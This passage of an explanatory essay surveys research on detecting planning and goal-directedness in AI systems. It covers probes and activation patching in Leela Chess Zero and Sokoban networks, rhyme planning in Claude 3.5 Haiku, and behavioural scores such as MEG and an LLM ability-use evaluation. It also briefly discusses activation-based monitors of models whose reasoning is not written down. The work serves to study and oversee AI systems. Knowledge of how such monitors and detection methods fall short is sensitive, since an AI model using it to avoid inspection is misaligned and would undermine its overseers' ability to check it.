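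Researchers may find that they can read information about a plan from a network's activations, or that changing this information changes the network's action. Only the second finding is evidence that the plan helps cause the action. Suppose a network worked like the mouse that discards its plans and always goes left. We could train a probe to read the planned move from its activations every time, but altering the plan would not change the network's action.

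Both findings require controls. A probe might compute a plan from a description of the situation, so researchers compare it with a probe given only the raw input or one attached to an untrained network. Damage almost anywhere in a network may change what it does, so they must also compare an intervention on the supposed plan with a similar one elsewhere.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine in 2024, normally combines a trained network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. It still reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess, either because it had learned to look ahead or because it recognised patterns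 typical of good moves.

The experiments used puzzles with a single winning move. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these were more likely to require look-ahead.

Leela has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. A probe used these to identify the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) in 92% of puzzles, although Leela had been given only the starting position. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, so the probe alone does not explain the 92%.

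To test whether Leela used this information, Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of each position, such as the presence of one piece. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position, a method called activation patching. In layer 10 of 15, patching the square of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the square of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons, patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

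Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels through Leela's attention heads, the components that carry information from one square to another. One head often carried it from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had much less effect. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the second move was a rook move, for example, the rook heads could carry information about what the rook would attack from its new square. Blocking the heads for the right kind of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect.

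These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation for the results, but the positions tested were unusual. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several. A search process has to generate options and choose between them, so looking ahead along one line isn't enough.

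*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves of a line (counting both players' moves), and found evidence that the network considers several branches. Its look-ahead seemed to be near its limit at the seventh move. Probes also found some information about the second and fourth moves, which are the opponent's replies, but patching did not clearly show that this information affected Leela's choice. Jenner and colleagues had been unsure why the opponent's reply seemed to matter so little. They suggested that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from Leela doesn't make the first move look any worse.

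A network can also look ahead and then not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors, leanings towards certain moves that it acquired in training, override its look-ahead. Leela still counts as an agent if an agent is anything that contains a search, but if the search has to cause the behaviour, it may qualify in one position and not in another.

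### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for a full search is better in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in planner or model of the game. Earlier researchers had noticed that such networks solve more levels if they get extra time before their first move. We would expect this of a planner, but complicated rules of thumb might also produce it.

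Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. In both cases the answer could also be "never". Each probe received the activations for only one square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have worked out a route itself. The probes did far better than others given the raw contents of the board, and their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network went on computing, as if it were using the time to improve its plan.

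They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the player normally took the short one. A probe has a vector (a list of numbers) for each answer it can give. They tried to make the network plan the long route by adding the vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

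| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect. For the player's route in layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8% but varied widely across five sets of vectors, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. Some disturbances must therefore send the player the long way without encoding a plan. The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

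Bush and colleagues say that a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than their evidence for the other two, since it consists mainly of examples in which the network seems to drop a blocked route and find another.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled much of this gap by working out how a network of the same type builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. The researchers inspected each one and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. For instance, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square.

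Plans start as short segments next to the boxes and the targets. The network's weights extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and favor straight lines over turns. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it so that another route can replace it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

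Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account by intervening on the network. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they did the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which cut the share by 41.3%, and to the 37 other channels, which cut it by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other. They also strengthened the weights that extend segments, which let the network solve a level on a 40 × 40 grid although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained independently.

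Here too, a probe that could read the plan was not the best tool for changing it. When Taufeeque and colleagues altered the channels for box movements to make the player do something else, they succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe's vectors. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which helps it to predict moves but not to change them. Altering the channels that hold the next action just before the output worked 99.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning, because overwriting a decision at the last moment would also change the behaviour of a lookup table.

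Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a real mesa-optimizer, and their case is the strongest among these experiments. The network generates possible routes, eliminates bad ones and selects among the rest, and its moves depend on the result. But Hubinger and colleagues also require an explicitly represented objective, and it is less clear that the network has one. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a plan channel to an estimate of how good a move is. Training penalised every step, so such an estimate should be lower for a long route than for a short one, yet the channels don't record length. The network prefers short routes because they usually connect a box to a target first. This preference therefore results from how the search runs, and nobody could find it stored as a score. Whether it counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly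 we read "explicitly".

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a model might write a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second line, written by the model, ended with "rabbit". To follow the model's computation, they built a replacement model that breaks its activations down into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound.

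Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change the last word of the line by suppressing both features and activating one for "green". The same intervention had no such effect at any other position they tried, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The planned word also affected the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model phrased the line differently so that it could end with "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time.

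So the model had candidates for the last word in advance, and changing them changed what it wrote. That is planning in an ordinary sense, but the experiment doesn't show how the model chose between "rabbit" and "habit", or whether it scored them against any criterion. It may have a search process, or it may only have associations that activate rhyming words early. The researchers also found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the researchers' method may have missed the plans.

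*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the Claude study as qualitative and proposes much simpler techniques for detecting such planning, which it applies to rhyming poems and question answering. Faster methods would help researchers find out how common such planning is, since tracing features through one poem at a time is slow.

### Training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness

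Researchers could train a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems in general, instead of looking for a particular plan. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the idea that a goal-directed policy would be nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give rewards in only a few situations. A system with a sparse reward has to act well for a long time before it gets any reward.

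They generate one set of policies at random and another by optimising randomly chosen rewards. If a classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the optimised set, its goal-directedness is

G = p/(1 − p)

when the two sets are equally large. A policy with p = 0.8 gets a score of 4, because it is four times as likely to arise from optimising a random reward as from choosing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, the policies that scored highly tended to keep moving and to reach states with many exits.

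Results in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. In one check, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions in successful policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifier rated the spoiled policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

Both of these tests classify policies, and only the third uses activations. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model, on a set of maths problems. Some copies learned from every token in each answer, which they treat as equivalent to a dense reward, and others from only one or ten tokens, which they treat as equivalent to a sparse reward. They trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations, then tested it on copies trained on a different set of maths problems. It correctly ranked the copies trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

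The classifier recognised how many tokens a model had learned from, but nobody had shown that the models trained on one token pursued goals any more than the others did. Those models had also received much less feedback, so the classifier may have detected how much each model had learned. Xu and Rivera worried about a similar confusion in the taxi game. They didn't alter the activations to see whether the models' behaviour changed, so even if the classifier had found a trace of goal-directedness, we wouldn't know whether it affected what the models did.

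Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach. Researchers collect examples of systems they consider goal-directed and hope that a probe will generalise from them. Any mistake in choosing the examples carries over to the probe, and without an exact criterion for having a goal, nobody can check whether the probe classifies new systems correctly.

This objection is much weaker against the Sokoban probes, because their labels are the player's future moves, and anyone can check a prediction by letting the game continue. No later event provides a similar check on the label "goal-directed."

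Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may not work on another. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to predict which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance, but its input was the networks' raw weights rather than their activations, so the result is only weak evidence about probes like Xu and Rivera's. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in five separately trained Sokoban networks, which shows that similar training can produce them, at least when the architecture is the same.

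They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow in a grid where the only yellow thing is cheese. Its activations might then contain nothing about cheese, even though an observer would say it was looking for cheese. This resembles the maze-solver that learned to reach red things when its designers wanted it to reach doors. In that case, knowing what the system represents internally would be useful because it differs from what an observer would say.

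### What researchers still cannot inspect

The most complete of these accounts describes a small network that plays one game, and even there Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Leela has 109 million parameters, and Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of its algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that each explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku holds only for the prompt it came from, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

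A failure to find a search is also hard to interpret. Bush and colleagues had to guess beforehand which concepts the network might plan with. If they had guessed wrong, their probes could have found nothing even if the network was planning. Researchers can therefore confirm that some networks meet a definition based on search, but they have no comparable way to show that a large model doesn't.

A complete account of a model's mechanisms would settle such questions, but it has proved difficult to produce. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it described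 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. This makes it more important to inspect activations. Researchers can do that without understanding every mechanism. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Much of the improvement came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

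## Judging agency by how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who can't tell how a system chooses its actions may still be able to predict them by assuming that it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of belief and desire on this fact. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its circuits. From the design stance, we follow its program and assume that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer has certain information and wants to win, and work out the most reasonable move. The best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for the first two methods, but a human opponent could still use the third.

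The same method works for animals. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We expect the mouse to go to the cheese, even though we know nothing about its brain or its training.

Dennett later turned the method into a criterion for having beliefs and desires. *True Believers* (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have them. They are objective facts about the system, but we can discern them only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works. A later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that such a system qualifies "whatever its innards". The mouse with a planner and the mouse that looks up its moves in a table therefore qualify equally as wanting the cheese, even if the planner is in a laptop.

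This criterion could easily count too many things as agents. Dennett applied the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had described to him as always wanting to find the best way to ground. We could likewise predict that a dropped stone will hit the floor by assuming it wants to be there. If one successful prediction from some goal were enough, every system would count as an agent, because we could always construct a reward that fits its behaviour. The criterion can exclude systems only if it requires the goal to predict behaviour better than some alternative does.

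### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison exact. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. An observer calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each kind of description. If the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

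In the experiments, an object moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the object wants one of the balloons, with each equally likely to be the goal, and takes the best step towards it except for occasional errors. Under the device description, each move depends only on the object's previous move and on what is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The observer does not know the error rate or the device's responses in advance, and averages over all the possibilities.

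Suppose the object takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, towards the magenta balloon and away from the other three. Under the agent description, the probability that it wants the magenta balloon is 1/4, and the probability of ten correct steps, averaged over all error rates, is 1/11. The product is 1/44. Under the device description, the object has responded in the same way to the same situation ten times, which has an average probability of 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is then 286/330, or about 87%. The agent description would have a larger advantage if the route turned corners, because the goal implies the turns, while under the device description each new situation involves a separate choice between four moves.

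Orseau and colleagues tested six kinds of route. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means the better explanation is about 2.7 times as probable.

| What the object did | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
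| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Switched from one balloon to another on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The movements of the object that went straight to a balloon were over 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The object that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, because its balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions would rarely have led there. For the object that switched balloons, the agent description had to allow for a change of goal. Without this allowance, the agent description's number was 92.1, and the device description would have fitted better. The object that moved randomly fitted neither description well, but it had to be classified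 as one or the other, and it was classified as a device with a probability of 92%.

These results depend on allowing only four goals. We might describe the object following the walls as having the goal of avoiding them, but that goal wasn't on the list. For a general version, Orseau and colleagues propose allowing every computable goal and penalising complicated ones. A goal that takes ℓ bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ. A reward tailor-made for a policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so it gives the agent description no advantage.

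The penalty explains verdicts that would be odd if agency required an internal search. AlphaGo, a program that beat top human players at Go, contains a neural network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. A stone's fall is easier to describe with Newton's laws than as a wish to reach the ground, since the wish wouldn't explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

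But someone has to decide how to measure simplicity. A device description can include a program that works out the best way to pursue a goal, followed by the goal itself. The device description is then longer than the agent description only by the length of that program, however complex the behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But then the agent description isn't penalised for the time spent planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on goals, to 2^−2ℓ. The paper's subtitle describes this as a relative definition of agency, and whether something counts as an agent does depend on the observer's penalties and background knowledge.

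One of the two objections Kenton and colleagues raise concerns very small problems. The mouse that sees the cheese and moves left or right has four deterministic policies, so we can specify any of them in two bits. The description "it wants the cheese" can hardly be shorter than that, so a method based on shorter descriptions can't detect agency here, even if the mouse is an agent.

Their other objection is that the method considers only what the system actually does. It may therefore classify something, like the rock that is just the right size to block a pipe, as an agent because it happens to do what an agent would do. Observing the rock for longer wouldn't help, because it would keep blocking the pipe.

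*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking for consistency instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system can't see the whole state of the world. The test asks whether we can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about what is hidden, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and the goal. The answer is definite for a given system and problem, but someone still has to choose the problem. If we choose one with a single hidden state and a constant reward, every system seems to pass, because only one belief is possible and every action is equally good.

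### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

A utility alone doesn't predict the behaviour of a system that makes mistakes. For every average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. ("Maximum entropy" means "as random as possible".) This assumes nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

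π_β(d | o) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d given o)

where d is an action, o is what the system observes, and β is a number called the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the policy is completely random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more often. If β is negative, it favours bad actions. We can think of it as a noisy maximiser whose mistakes become less likely as they become more costly.

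MEG is the score of the noisy maximiser that best predicts the system's actual policy π:

MEG = max over β of the average under π of [log π_β(d | o) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the logarithms are natural. If a system makes several decisions, we add up their terms.

The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The noisy maximiser goes towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals the mouse's 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. With this β, the average log probability of the mouse's action is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

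For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the prediction keeps improving as β grows. The log probability approaches 0, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

The same calculation scores the three altered mice. The one that discards its plan and always goes left moves towards the cheese half the time. If the noisy maximiser goes towards the cheese with probability p, its average log probability is (log p + log(1 − p))/2, which is highest at p = 1/2, so the best prediction is a random guess and the score is 0. The mouse with the crossed wire always goes away from the cheese. A very negative β predicts this perfectly, so it scores 0.69. The mouse that looks up its moves has the same policy as the original and also scores 0.69.

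The high score for the reversed mouse is deliberate. MacDermott and colleagues want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely as consistently finding it. They note that the score could be made negative for any system that does worse than chance, which would give the reversed mouse −0.69. With or without the minus sign, the score doesn't show that this mouse has a planner that is trying to get the cheese.

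Fitting β also makes the units of utility irrelevant. If we fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's average log probability would be −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, and −0.018 with +2 and −2, although both pairs represent the same preference. With β free to vary, doubling the utility halves the best β and leaves the prediction unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is never negative and that it is 0 whenever the system can't affect the utility. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores from problems of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

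For longer tasks, their algorithm starts with a guess at β. It works backwards from the last decision, valuing each action by its immediate utility plus the utility a noisy maximiser could expect afterwards. This gives a complete noisy policy. The algorithm then compares the average utility of this policy with that of the observed policy, raising β if the observed policy's average is higher and lowering β if it is lower. It repeats these steps until the two averages match. There is only one local maximum, so this procedure finds the best β.

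If we don't know the utility, we can try a class of utilities and take the highest score. The algorithm then represents the utility by a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters along with β. This search can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score. Both versions require an environment in which we can try out different policies, not just a record of what the system did.

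### Two tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind carries the system one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, a proportion ε of an optimal policy's actions was made random. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 0.5, and stayed below 0.01 from ε = 0.7. When the algorithm could choose any utility over states, the score fell from 26.1 at ε = 0.1 to 0.09 at ε = 0.9. Goals became less useful for predicting the policy as it became more random, and by ε = 0.9 no goal helped much.

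In the other experiment, all the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward generally fell as the goal became easier to reach, although it rose slightly at the end. Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The score for the best utility found stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy's route better than the true reward did. When the goal was a single square, the best utility found scored lower than the true reward, so the search had missed a better one.

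The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, but making a tenth of its actions random seems to have cut the score to 2.4. This is probably because random mistakes are as likely to lead over the cliff as to cause a harmless detour. A noisy maximiser rarely makes such serious mistakes, so it can match the low average utility only if β is small. It then predicts many harmless mistakes that the policy doesn't make. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' experiments make mistakes at a fixed rate, whatever the consequences, and would have fitted this policy much better. A low score may therefore mean that a system's mistakes differ from those of a noisy maximiser.

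### Which variables the goal may mention

The best utility in that experiment could depend only on where the system was, not on what it did. This restriction is how MEG avoids triviality, because it rules out tailor-made utilities that reward a system for the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead penalise complicated utilities, as Orseau and colleagues do.

The mouse example shows how much the choice of variables matters. Each column of this table gives the best score that any utility function over the named variables achieves.

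| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Which side it ends up on | Its own move and the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Plan discarded | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Direction reversed | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Choices copied into a table | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse that moves deterministically gets the maximum, because some utility function rewards exactly its moves. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same is true of any deterministic policy, and that we would therefore learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text.

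The observer has to exclude from the utility both the actions and anything that records them too closely. In this grid, the side where the mouse ends up records its move, so the mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for wanting to be on the left. That may be a real goal, but we couldn't tell from these data. If the utility could depend on a full record of the moves, like the logbook in the cellar, every deterministic policy would score the maximum again.

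The original mouse scores 0 in the middle column because it goes to each side equally often. Someone who measured only its final position would conclude that it had no goal. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and treat MEG as a measure of how much evidence of a goal certain variables provide. A system that scores 0 on those variables may still have a goal that concerns something else.

MEG handles very small problems better than the comparison of agents with devices does, since one choice between two moves is enough for a positive score. It doesn't solve the problem of the rock in the pipe, though. Suppose we treat staying and rolling away as the rock's two actions. The rock always stays, which is the best way to reduce the flow of water, so it scores 0.69. MEG compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing, although knowing that rocks stay where they are would predict the behaviour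 just as well. The score also depends on the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of a maze and get very different scores.

### Missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against behavioural measures with variations on the mouse example. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so all its strategies are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

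MEG is 0 in all three cases. If every action has the same expected utility, the noisy maximiser chooses at random whatever β is, and can't predict better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this may resolve the case of the stone, but say that the black hole depends on how we model the situation. They also correctly observe that 0 is then the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. A mouse might search an empty grid thoroughly because it expects to find cheese. An observer could detect this by scoring the mouse on how much of the grid it covers, or by putting it in a grid that contains cheese, but would miss the goal by looking only at whether it got cheese in the empty grid.

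Their objection about granularity, or how finely we describe a goal, is more serious. Someone may want to win a tennis match, or to win it by a certain margin. We can't practically list every version of a goal, and the score depends on which ones we list. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the same policy scored 18.9 for the true goal and 35.4 for a narrower one.

Experiments can help show how specific a goal is. If we offer the mouse cream cheese in one grid and buffalo cheese in another, we can see whether it goes for both. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, it is at least as goal-directed towards the cheese as towards relieving its hunger. So we can find evidence of a goal without following its consequences indefinitely, although we may mistake a means for an end. Granularity therefore makes it hard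 to say exactly what a system wants, but it is less of an obstacle to finding out whether some goal predicts the system's behaviour better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two competing mice raises a practical difficulty, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could make the calculation manageable by treating the second mouse as part of the environment, but the predictions will be wrong if that mouse adapts to the first.

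Their general doubt about whether such scores are objective applies to MEG, but two observers who agree on the variables, the utilities and the environment will both get 0.19 for the 80% mouse and 0 for the one that always goes left. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. That may be a better way to discover dangerous behaviour, but an observer would still need a criterion for deciding which behaviour was goal-directed.

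### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A mouse may go the wrong way because it doesn't want the cheese or because it can't smell it. MEG gives a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

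GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

where each result is an average over many runs. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The researchers estimate how well a model would do at full ability by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure any block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so the model should take several and average them. In a separate test, the model only reports the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then run 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. This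 gives them an estimate of how tall the model's towers should be.

With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17. Suppose a model's measuring errors should reduce its average to 16.8, but its towers average 16.35. Its score is then (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it built towers as tall as its measurements allowed.

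In a second task, the model knows the blocks' heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. This requires thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best, and the researchers test each of these abilities separately. In a third task, the model must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions change at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for three, four and five blocks.

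Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short in the two tasks that involved measuring. All eight models took significantly fewer measurements when measuring heights was only a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

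The scores differed from ordinary performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they built as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had built almost perfectly in that test but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling down and the model could rebuild it or give up.

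Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models did worse on whole tasks because the conversations were longer. They led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation that was at least as long as before. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

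It is less certain that these models lacked motivation. A model may fail to combine its abilities because it plans badly, although Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach. Developers may also have trained the models to answer briefly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing a different goal quite effectively. The score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't show that a model has no goals.

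Fixing the goal in advance prevents anyone from inventing one to fit the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking ability into account could also deal with the stone and the black hole. But the formula gives no answer in those cases, because if nothing the system can do makes any difference, its result at full ability equals the random result and the score is 0 divided by 0.

The models in this study are now old, and the researchers couldn't test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues have since studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons before each move, in grid mazes. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following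 habits such as preferring to go right.

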